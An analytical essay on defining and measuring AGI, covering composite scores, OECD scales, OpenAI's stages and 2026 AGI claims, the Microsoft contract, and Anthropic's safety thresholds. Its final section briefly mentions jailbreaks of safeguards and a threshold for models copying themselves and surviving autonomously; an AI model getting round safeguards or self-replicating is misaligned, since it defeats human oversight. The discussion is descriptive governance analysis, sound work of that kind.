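The 58% is an earlier total for GPT-5. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0 rather than 16%. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces zeros with one millionth, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. If he had chosen a number a thousand times smaller, the 16% would have been about 8%. His combined measure is less sensitive to this choice, and would drop only to about 22% with a true zero.

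Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose only improvement is a score of 30% for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean rises from 58% to 61%, while its geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. Fourati thinks a big jump is right, since the weakest ability limits the rest. He argues that his measure is more realistic because 24% is close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because percentages of different things can agree by chance, and there is no particular reason why the evenness of a profile should match a share of puzzles solved.

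The geometric mean also gives a strange result for some people. A profoundly deaf person with full marks in nine domains and none in auditory processing would have an arithmetic mean of 90% but a geometric mean of 0, even though deaf people clearly have general intelligence. A zero seems to matter most when other abilities depend on the missing one. That is plausibly true of long-term memory and isn't true of hearing, but a formula that treats all ten domains alike gives a zero in either one the same effect.

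Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the total "could be misleading", and that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would in effect have amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten domain scores alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components, which is hard to reconcile with a score that adds the components up.

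### Should every domain count the same?

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason given enough time, but a system that retains nothing can't build on its experience. Giving speed and memory storage ten points each treats the two failures as equally serious.

He would set the weights partly by how strongly each ability correlates with g in people, and partly by judging which abilities the others rely on. His illustrative version gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, 12% each to working memory and to reading and writing, 8% each to vision and hearing, 7% each to storing and retrieving memories, and 6% to speed. These weights raise GPT-4's score from 27% to 30% and GPT-5's from 57% to 64%.

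Reynolds objects that equal weights are too lenient on a system without memory, but his own weights cut the penalty from ten points to seven. One cause is that he splits storage and retrieval into two abilities, while the underlying theory treats them as a single broad one. A deeper problem is that the human data record differences among people, nearly all of whom can remember yesterday, so the data can't show how much a mind loses when that ability is missing altogether. Reynolds acknowledges that correlations in people are a stopgap. He hopes researchers will eventually weaken one ability at a time in AI systems and see what else gets worse.

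Until then, he suggests publishing the equal-weight score with a range of scores under other weights. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and say they chose equal ones to reward breadth. Reynolds is right that equal weights are as much of a choice as any others. But GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 whatever the weights, because it did better in seven domains and equally well in the other three. The weights affect only the size of that gap and how far GPT-5 remains from AGI.

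Reynolds also objects that Hendrycks and colleagues test a system once, which may not distinguish a lasting ability from a temporary one. He proposes teaching a model something new, then testing it in fresh sessions after one day, three days and a week. Testers would also cut back its context window and search tools to see how much of its performance remained. In his example, two systems each score 80% at recalling information. Without these aids, one falls to 20% and the other to 65%, and he would credit only the second with much ability of its own. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, test a system with its built-in tools because that is how people use it. An employer would probably care more about their result, but Reynolds's test better shows whether a model has learned anything.

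He combines three such measures of stability with a geometric mean, which works well here because a weak score pulls the result down without bringing it close to zero. A system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.55, compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.67.

People can also use the phrase "well-educated adult" without applying the test that goes with it. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform such an adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under definitions based on task performance and failed under the test that Hendrycks and colleagues built. He did all the scoring himself, but the failure is easy to confirm from the zero for memory storage. He concludes that the main definitions of AGI measure different quantities.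 If so, a percentage of progress towards AGI means little unless the quantity is specified.

### "80% of the way"

In late August 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, estimated that the company was 80% of the way to AGI. The remark apparently comes from interviews with OpenAI's leaders for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, a TIME feature (Heath, 2026). It spread quickly, and readers could easily have taken it for an update to the 57%.

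OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any tasks, scores or weights behind the figure. TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* ("OpenAI says it will achieve AGI by year-end", 2026) points out that nobody outside the company can check the denominator.

Chen may have meant that OpenAI had solved 80% of the research problems, or he may just have meant "most of the way there". The figure doesn't work as the share of economically valuable work at which AI could outperform people, because OpenAI would then already have met its charter's definition of AGI, which requires only "most" such work. It doesn't work as a share of elapsed time either. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so the remaining fifth would have put AGI in 2029, but TMTPost reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

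OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given a similar figure earlier in the year. He considered AGI "70-80% there" by his personal definition, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*. The 80% in that headline is a separate figure, which could mean that AI writes 80% of the lines or that it has some part in producing them. Eight days after Heath's article, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The two executives were giving opinions, and there's no sign that they were using the same scale, so their statements don't show that the company covered the last fifth of the distance in about a week.

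Chen knows far more about OpenAI's unreleased models than outsiders do, so his opinion is some evidence that the company's researchers were optimistic. But it can't be compared with the 57% or used to work out a date. TMTPost suggests that OpenAI could make such claims checkable by showing that an internal system clearly beats people on a broad set of economically valuable tasks, sampled independently rather than picked for a demonstration.

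### Nine scales and no total

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, avoids the problem of combining scores by rating nine domains separately in its AI Capability Indicators. The indicators come from a project on AI and the future of skills, which compares what machines and people can do. Seven domains are broadly cognitive: language, vision, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition (grouped with critical thinking) and knowledge (grouped with learning and memory). The other two, manipulation and robotic intelligence, cover physical abilities, which Google DeepMind leaves out, as do Hendrycks and colleagues.

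For each domain, a separate group of specialists wrote a scale of five levels, describing each level with examples. On the social scale, an AI at level 2 can recognize individuals and apply past experience to recurring problems. At level 4, it can attract a waiter's attention or judge when to interrupt a group. The specialists placed existing systems on the scales by comparing them with these descriptions, using whatever evidence their field had. The table shows four of the domains.

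| Domain | Main evidence | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Benchmarks for half of about 40 types of task | The most advanced language models: about 3. Apple's Siri: a low 2 |
| Social interaction | Few benchmarks, so mostly example systems | ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO: both 2 |
| Problem solving | AI benchmarks, tests for people and example systems | Language models: 3 for understanding everyday wording, nearer 1 for the kinds of problems they can handle |
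| Creativity | No comprehensive benchmark, so mostly example systems | Current systems: up to 3 |

The ratings are old by the field's standards, since ChatGPT 4o dates from 2024. The OECD published the indicators in beta because it expected to revise them with AI researchers and psychologists as the technology changed.

Rating each ability separately, with no overall level, has advantages. A high rating for language can't hide a low one for social skills, and nobody has to decide how much mathematics should count relative to memory. A school system deciding which skills to teach, or an employer redesigning a job, can look up the relevant scales and ignore the others. Specialists can also revise the scale for vision without changing any AI system's rating for creativity.

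Rating each domain separately still leaves the problem of combining abilities within a domain. ChatGPT 4o and the robot dog AIBO share level 2 in social interaction, but ChatGPT has no body and AIBO is worse at solving social problems. The OECD's specialists considered seven aspects of social ability but had to settle on one number. For problem solving, they instead gave language models a 3 for one aspect and roughly a 1 for another. These separate ratings are more informative, but they leave open which level the models have reached in problem solving.

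Some of the levels also mix what a system can do with how its developers built it. Level 1 in language includes matching keywords and following rules written by people, while level 4 requires that developers can release major new versions without significant changes to the architecture. A system might write well enough for level 4 but fail that requirement. Some of the level 5 descriptions go beyond human ability. A level 5 system can learn any language on the fly from a small dataset and has "unlimited, adaptive social memory".

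The two 2025 proposals can seem to contradict each other because they are worded differently. The OECD's specialists credited ChatGPT 4o with strong social memory, while Hendrycks and colleagues scored the later GPT-5 at zero for storing memories. The OECD also wrote that AI lacks theory of mind, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for it. Progress between the two models may explain part of the difference. But Hendrycks and colleagues test theory of mind with short written puzzles, such as whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are moldy, while the OECD was thinking of live interaction, where an AI has to pick up on people's intentions as it goes.

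Without a total score, it is sometimes impossible to say which of two systems is more advanced. A system that is ahead on all nine scales clearly is, but if one is ahead in language and the other in vision, the answer depends on what someone wants to use them for. The lack of a clear order may accurately reflect how the two systems differ. Averaging the nine levels wouldn't give a meaningful answer, since the scales are ordinal.

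Forecasters and lawmakers lose more from having separate levels, since they often need a single event to date or attach a rule to. They could choose one level on one scale and ask, for instance, when AI will reach level 4 in social interaction. But that level also includes understanding people's motives, handling ambiguity and keeping a clear role in a group. Two judges could watch the same system catch a waiter's eye and still disagree about whether it had reached the level.

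## OpenAI's five stages and the 2026 claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI's scheme for grading AI has five stages, each with a one-line description, and no scores or tests. The company showed the stages to its staff on July 9, 2024, and Bloomberg reported them two days later. The middle column of the table gives the internal document's wording, as reproduced in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*. The last column adds details from PYMNTS and from Sharon Goldman's *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (2024).

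| Stage | OpenAI's wording | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Includes the chatbots of 2024 |
| 2, Reasoners | Human-level problem solving | Solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3, Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days acting for a user |
| 4, Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can develop innovations |
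| 5, Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | None |

OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at stage 1 and "on the cusp" of stage 2. Later that month the company posted that the levels were "a work in progress" and that it would share more soon, according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024). It doesn't seem to have published a fuller version.

Instead, Sam Altman said in September 2024 that o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, was taking OpenAI to the beginning of stage 2. He expected stage 3 to follow "relatively quickly" (Axios, *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry*, 2024). He then predicted that in 2025 the first AI agents would join the workforce and noticeably change what companies produce. A year later, Palazzolo and Muppidi described that prediction as a disappointment in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's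 Year of Agents?*.

In May 2025 Altman gave investors another timeline. As the blogger Kuo summarizes it, 2025 would be the year of assistants, 2026 the year AI entered research, and 2027 the year it moved into the physical world. The first two steps resemble stages 3 and 4, but the third isn't on OpenAI's list. The company doesn't seem to have announced reaching any stage after the second.

### Kinds of ability and amounts of it

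The five stages describe different sorts of thing. "Chatbots" refers to how people use a system, "Reasoners" to how well it solves problems, "Agents" to whether it acts, "Innovators" to what it produces, and "Organizations" to how much work it can coordinate. The stages therefore resemble a list of roles, and it isn't obvious why Agents should rank above Reasoners.

Each of these abilities also varies in degree, which the short descriptions leave out. Even a thermostat takes actions, and a search engine can aid in invention. The detail about agents working for several days is useful because it gives a testable quantity. Google DeepMind's grid avoids most of this problem by rating performance, generality and autonomy separately.

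The order of the stages is also an assumption. Many people can work for weeks without supervision but couldn't solve doctorate-level problems. A taxi firm can run well even if nobody in it has a doctorate or has invented anything. An AI system might therefore reach stage 5 for some organizations without having reached stage 2 or stage 4. It might also have an original idea in a single answer, which doesn't require the ability to act for days.

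Altman justified part of the order by saying that stage 2 makes stage 3 possible. This is plausible, because an agent that reasons well can plan ahead and notice its own mistakes. But it's a prediction about how the technology will develop, and the order depends on a similar prediction for every other step. If any of these predictions is wrong, a system's highest stage won't show whether it has the abilities listed in the stages below.

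Goldman noticed that neither AGI nor ASI appears on the list, although OpenAI was founded to build AGI. She asked whether AGI would arrive at stage 4, stage 5 or a later stage that OpenAI hadn't mentioned. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI outlines plan for AGI* described the same list as five steps to superintelligence.

Both readings are possible because organizations vary so much. No single person can do the work of an airline, so an AI that could do it would be superhuman in at least one important sense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a large group of minds working together as one form of superintelligence, even if none of them is remarkable alone. But a bakery with four employees is an organization too, and an AI that could do all its office work might be well within the human range. Without knowing which organizations OpenAI had in mind, nobody can say whether stage 5 comes before AGI, at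 the same time or long after it.

### Do the systems of 2026 fit the order?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. That work alone makes it an Innovator by the wording of stage 4, "AI that can aid in invention". Around the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company says a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then helped formalize and check it.

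Astra's record as an agent is more mixed. The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on AGI, collected the model's results in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored lower on three tests of agents, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (using ordinary computer software), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working at a command line) and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

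These percentages can't be compared directly, because some of the tests may be harder for everyone. A score of 41.4% doesn't show that an average office worker would do better. Still, it's hard to say that a model finished stage 3 before moving on to stage 4 when it fails more than a quarter of its software tasks. M. G. Siegler (2026) made the same complaint in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, writing that his computer still couldn't arrange to get his mother home from the airport, even though AGI had supposedly arrived.

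Whether the order holds depends on what "reaching" a stage means. The first convincing examples of chatbots, reasoners, agents and innovators did appear in roughly the order OpenAI listed. But if reaching a stage means being dependable at it, the order seems not to hold, because AI now seems more dependable at mathematical discovery than at some kinds of routine computer work. An employer deciding what to delegate would care about dependability, while a historian of AI might care more about first examples.

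Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, might not even grant that Astra is an innovator. He told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that the model did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. But Stage 4 requires only that an AI help with invention, which a fast assistant can do without a creative spark.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

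OpenAI's leaders were talking about AGI again before Astra came out. TMTPost reported that Altman forecast an internal AGI system by the end of 2026, but the forecast includes no test for whether a system qualifies. Outsiders can't see the system, and Altman would judge whether it qualified, so it's hard to imagine evidence that would prove him wrong.

Altman has also been inconsistent about the term AGI. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a short item about a Forbes profile, quotes him as saying OpenAI had "basically" built AGI or come very close. A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs. More recently he said on a podcast that AGI was poorly defined and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

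At the press briefing for Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on this model as the arrival of AGI. He left that for users to decide, then closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer a trigger in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said the model that crossed most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

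OpenAI's one formal classification that day was to rate Astra "critical" for cybersecurity under its preparedness framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. The rating means that a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had delayed the release for more safety testing because it thought Astra might reach that threshold. The AGI claim came with no comparable description of abilities, and nothing about the release depended on it.

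Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X, without Brockman's hedges, that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of the firm that built the data center, who had called its site in Texas "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) describes his interest in the claim. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, Huang promised 400,000 more in his post, and Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February.

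Huang had also declared AGI in March, and TechSpot thought he sounded like a chip salesman both times. His standard in March was whether an AI could build a company worth a billion dollars, but he gave none in September.

On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Huang and Pachocki may have agreed about what Astra could do, even though Huang was celebrating its abilities and Pachocki was worried about them. The word AGI wouldn't have made either man's case more precise.

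Gary Marcus criticized Huang for offering "no evidence and no definitions". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticized both of OpenAI's definitions. She told Information Age that the charter's "most economically valuable work" depends on what a society happens to pay for, and that "generally smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks or with which tools.

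Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he'd eat his hat if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. On Humanity's First Exam, which came out less than three months later, even a newer version of Astra didn't get all the easy questions right every time. Walsh was probably right, though this result doesn't quite settle it, because a model that sometimes gets a question wrong may still be able to answer it.

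The critics have been inconsistent too. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* points out that Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI* but answered Huang with criteria from a bet, ten tasks he and Miles Brundage had chosen, several of which look closer to superintelligence. The consultancy's own view is that AGI has arrived at a low level, which is reasonable only if one accepts its definition.

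### Two scores for one model

A few days after Huang's post, the AGI Society tried to check the claim. It found that neither Huang nor Brockman had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that the field has no generally accepted test for AGI. It therefore assessed Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed.

The tests include Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something its designers can't explain. In the coffee test, credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Nobody had run the imitation game or the Lovelace Test on Astra, so the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for those two.

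The comparison also leaves unclear which system is supposed to be AGI. The model OpenAI released was different from the one that generated the proposed Navier–Stokes proof. Having one system that can prove theorems and another that can operate a computer doesn't make either one general.

The strongest evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mostly from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game.

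With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The two famous scores are the best result with each harness, but they come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the table compares the harnesses at matching settings.

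| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Changing the harness adds about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Astra scores almost the same at every effort level with the adapter, but with the standard harness it needs a lot of effort to make up for what it loses between requests.

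ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Astra fell well short of that. The standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, and anyone can read the notes. But people remember their reasoning between moves when they play a game, so the adapter seems closer to how people play. It's also closer to what OpenAI's customers use. I would trust the 99.9% more as a description of what Astra can do in these games, and the 62.7% more for comparing it with a rival.

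At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of the levels than the median person who completed them. ARC Prize had calculated these medians by testing about 500 members of the public. Because people who gave up on a level don't count toward its median, this is a tougher standard than the ordinary player's performance.

Even so, ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and it had warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test a small part of that ability, since they have fixed rules and a definite goal, whereas someone starting a new job often has to work out what the goal should be.

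### One claim under five kinds of definition

Aguilera Briones tested the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many tasks. He sorted definitions of AGI into five families according to what each counts as achieving AGI. Whether the claim holds depends on which family is used, which helps explain why such disputes don't get settled.

| Family | What counts | Example | Result |
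|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Beating people at a set of tasks | Everyday claims that AI is "better than most people" | Can pass, if the tasks seem broad enough |
| Economic | Doing people's jobs | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Capability levels | A place in a graded scheme | Google DeepMind's grid | Only "Emerging" |
| Psychometric | Matching a whole profile of human abilities | The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues | Fails |
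| Skill acquisition | Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently | The ARC-AGI benchmarks | Fails |

He adds a sixth position, held by people who think no single definition is possible or desirable and therefore refuse to give a verdict.

The performance family of definitions is the easiest to satisfy because whoever claims AGI has arrived can choose the tasks. They can pick writing, coding and analysis, and leave out remembering last week's meeting. Defenders of the claim fairly reply that if a system already does most of what an educated adult gets paid to do, insisting on human-like memory or unfamiliar puzzles unfairly raises the standard. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument for choosing one definition over another, but objects that people usually make the choice without saying so.

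One row of his table is already dated. When he wrote, the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition had solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Astra has since scored 99.9% on the next version of the benchmark. The tests differ, so the two scores don't measure a rise on a single scale. Still, Astra's results make a verdict of failure under the fifth family much harder to defend, although skeptics can still point to the standard harness.

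Aguilera Briones argues that evidence about capabilities can't settle the dispute by itself until people agree on what to count. That's right for a system that meets some definitions and fails others, but the disagreement over definitions would stop mattering in practice if a system met all five. So the confusion of 2026 may exist partly because AI has so far met the easier definitions but not the harder ones.

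### When AGI was a term in a contract

Most arguments about whether AGI has arrived have no practical consequences, but the answer used to have legal force between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer.

Under the original terms, OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licenses covered only technology from before that point. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* adds that Microsoft could keep using existing models after a declaration but risked losing access to later ones. It also reports that reaching a set level of profit could have the same effect as a declaration. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to build AGI itself.

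This gave both companies a commercial interest in how AGI was defined. OpenAI could free itself from an obligation by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft would benefit from a late declaration or none. The Verge's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’* mentions reports that Microsoft defined AGI as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits. The Verge also heard that OpenAI was planning to combine its models into an "AGI" offering, possibly to reach the goal sooner.

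A profit threshold is useful because accountants can check it, but profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A mediocre chatbot might eventually pass with enough advertising, and a brilliant system would fail if its owner gave it away.

The companies have since changed the terms twice.

| Terms | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | OpenAI's board | Whether Microsoft's licenses cover new technology |
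| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it, then an independent expert panel verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods and OpenAI's payments to it |
| April 2026 | No one, in the published terms | Nothing, in the published terms |

The October 2025 agreement took the final decision on AGI away from OpenAI and reduced its consequences. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with others.

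An expert panel is a sensible way to stop one side from judging its own case, but the announcement didn't define AGI for the panel or say how its members would be chosen. Under the definitions that Aguilera Briones compared, five careful experts could have reached several different verdicts about the same model, with large sums depending on which verdict won a majority.

Since April 2026, Microsoft has no longer needed to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI before working out what either company owes (Quartz (2026)). OpenAI's payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive (Microsoft (2026)). The published terms don't mention AGI. Aguilera Briones notes that the companies haven't explained why they made the change, so it doesn't prove that they found the AGI trigger unworkable.

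If OpenAI had formally declared AGI in early 2026, it would have had to convince a panel, and Microsoft would have had a strong reason to contest the verdict. By September, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without affecting anyone's licenses. His claim may have been sincere, but it carried much less risk than it would have earlier in the year.

### A fuzzy cloud or the Bay Area

Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board until late 2023, when the board still had the power to decide that AGI had arrived. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022 and now gets in the way. She compares it to a cloud of related ideas. When AI was far from all of them, "AGI" pointed in a clear enough direction, toward systems much more general than a spam filter or a program that reads zip codes. Today's systems are inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others',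 so two people who use the word may mean completely different things.

She blames the unevenness of AI abilities. If AI had improved evenly, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time, and nobody would have needed to choose between them. Instead, by early 2026, serious people had announced AGI at least three times, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

The researchers Musser interviewed disagree widely about AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas still thinks it came with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to read the whole internet first. Because they disagree about what counts as intelligence, a better score on a mathematics test wouldn't change either man's mind.

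Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares the approach to AGI to a drive to the Bay Area, a destination that is clear from far away but grows vague as you get close. A driver leaving Denver knows which way to go. In Vacaville, an hour from San Francisco, the passengers might argue about whether they're there yet. Their argument is a good sign that they have nearly arrived, and it doesn't mean that the Bay Area was a bad destination to name in Denver.

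I think this usefully corrects Toner. People now argue seriously about whether AGI is here, and nobody had that argument about spam filters. Uncertainty over whether such a vague term applies is therefore a rough sign of how far AI has come.

An AI system can reach the level expected of AGI in mathematics while still falling well short in long-term memory, and then the question of whether AGI has arrived has no good answer. Anyone making plans also needs a more specific definition. A government preparing for job losses and a lab worried about losing control of its models may both say "AGI", but they are planning for different events.

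Toner advises naming specific events, such as AI fully automating AI research, adapting as well as people do, or no longer needing humans to supply its energy and chips. She would keep the word "superintelligence" for now, because AI is still far enough from it for the word to indicate a direction.

Altman had already moved partway toward this approach. In October 2025 he said that OpenAI's goal was a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that the company would define what that meant "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI" (TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*). That goal is easier to check than stage 4 or an "AGI era", but OpenAI would still have to specify which research the system must do, how good the results must be and how much human help it may have.

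## Thresholds that trigger safeguards: Anthropic's safety levels and OpenAI's perplexity limits

No one had to act when OpenAI welcomed reporters to the AGI era. But a developer can attach duties to a capability level by promising to guard a model more closely, or hold back the next one, once the model can do certain dangerous things. The threshold then has to mark the point at which people should act.

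In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a promise of this kind called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic based the policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, which laboratories use to match their precautions to the microbes they handle. Staff who work with harmless bacteria at level 1 need little more than gloves and a sink, while staff who work with Ebola at level 4 need protection such as sealed suits with their own air supply.

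| Level in 2023 | Which models it covered | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Models with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | Nothing special |
| ASL-2 | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities, but little dangerous help that a search engine couldn't give. Claude was here | Basic security, testing and rules for users |
| ASL-3 | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early autonomy | Much stronger security, and no release if expert testers could get catastrophic help from the model |
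| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

The comparison with microbes is helpful but incomplete. Biologists can classify Ebola by what it has done to people, but a new model has no such history, so Anthropic has to predict what people could do with it. A model can also become more capable after testing, because users find better prompts or connect it to better tools.

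In October 2024 Anthropic redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards, where the term had previously covered models as well. Separate "capability thresholds" now determined which safeguards a model needed. The following March Anthropic dropped a plan to define the tests for each level before reaching it, arguing that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This would be expected if AI abilities develop unevenly, since a model might become dangerous in biology years before it could run a research project alone, or the other way round.

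Anthropic also moved one threshold that it had set too low. Its first policy treated early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own as a reason to require ASL-3 safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It later decided that these abilities didn't need such strong protection and used them to trigger further testing instead.

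### Protections without proof

The threshold that has mattered most in practice concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.

Nobody can test this directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a substitute in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without, and testers compare their success rates. Suppose 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 9 of 50 succeed with it. The rate rises from 10% to 18%, but a difference of four people could easily be due to chance. Even if a larger trial confirmed the increase, someone would have to decide whether eight percentage points count as "significant" help, and whether success in a simulation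 predicts success in a real attack.

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it hadn't concluded that it had. Anthropic had been able to rule this out for every earlier model.

That was enough because Anthropic changed its policy in October 2024. Before then, it had relied on tests specified in advance. Afterwards, anyone who wanted to keep the weaker safeguards had to show that the model was still far enough from the threshold.

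The ASL-3 protections include:

- classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen conversations for dangerous content
- exemptions from the classifiers for users Anthropic trusts
- rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways of getting around the safeguards)
- stronger security against theft of the model

Anthropic adjusted the safeguards as well as the threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect about a week before the launch of Opus 4, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a widely shared jailbreak would make this possible more easily than a theft would. The argument is sensible, but the change meant that ASL-3 required slightly less security in late May than it had at the start of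 the month.

### When a rough threshold is good enough

A simple calculation shows why Anthropic could act without settling whether Opus 4 was over the line. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, c the cost of the protections, and h the harm they would prevent if it has. The protections are worth having when p × h is greater than c, or in other words when

p > c ÷ h.

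If the harm is 200 times the cost of the protections, they are worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%. If one expert thinks there's a 5% chance that the model has crossed the threshold and another thinks it's 60%, both should switch the protections on. A better test might settle their disagreement without changing that decision.

The same vagueness causes much more trouble when the response itself causes large losses. If the response is to stop training new models, the harm prevented might be only four times the loss, and the probability would have to exceed 25% to justify stopping. The two experts would then disagree about what to do, and the company would have a strong reason to prefer the lower estimate. These numbers are invented, but classifiers that sometimes block a legitimate biology question clearly cause smaller losses than a halt to development.

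Treating a threshold as crossed whenever a developer can't rule it out has another limitation. As models improve, developers may be unable to rule it out for any of them, and the threshold would then no longer distinguish between models. Anthropic had this problem with its threshold for AI research.

### Doubling the pace of AI research

Anthropic worries about AI that speeds up AI research because all the other dangers could then arrive before anyone can prepare for them. In a February 2026 update, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for this capability. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

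Those assessments had included surveys asking some of its own staff whether the model could do a junior researcher's job. Staff who use a model every day know things about it that a benchmark can't show. But they work for the company that would face the consequences if they said yes, and they may disagree about what a junior researcher's job involves.

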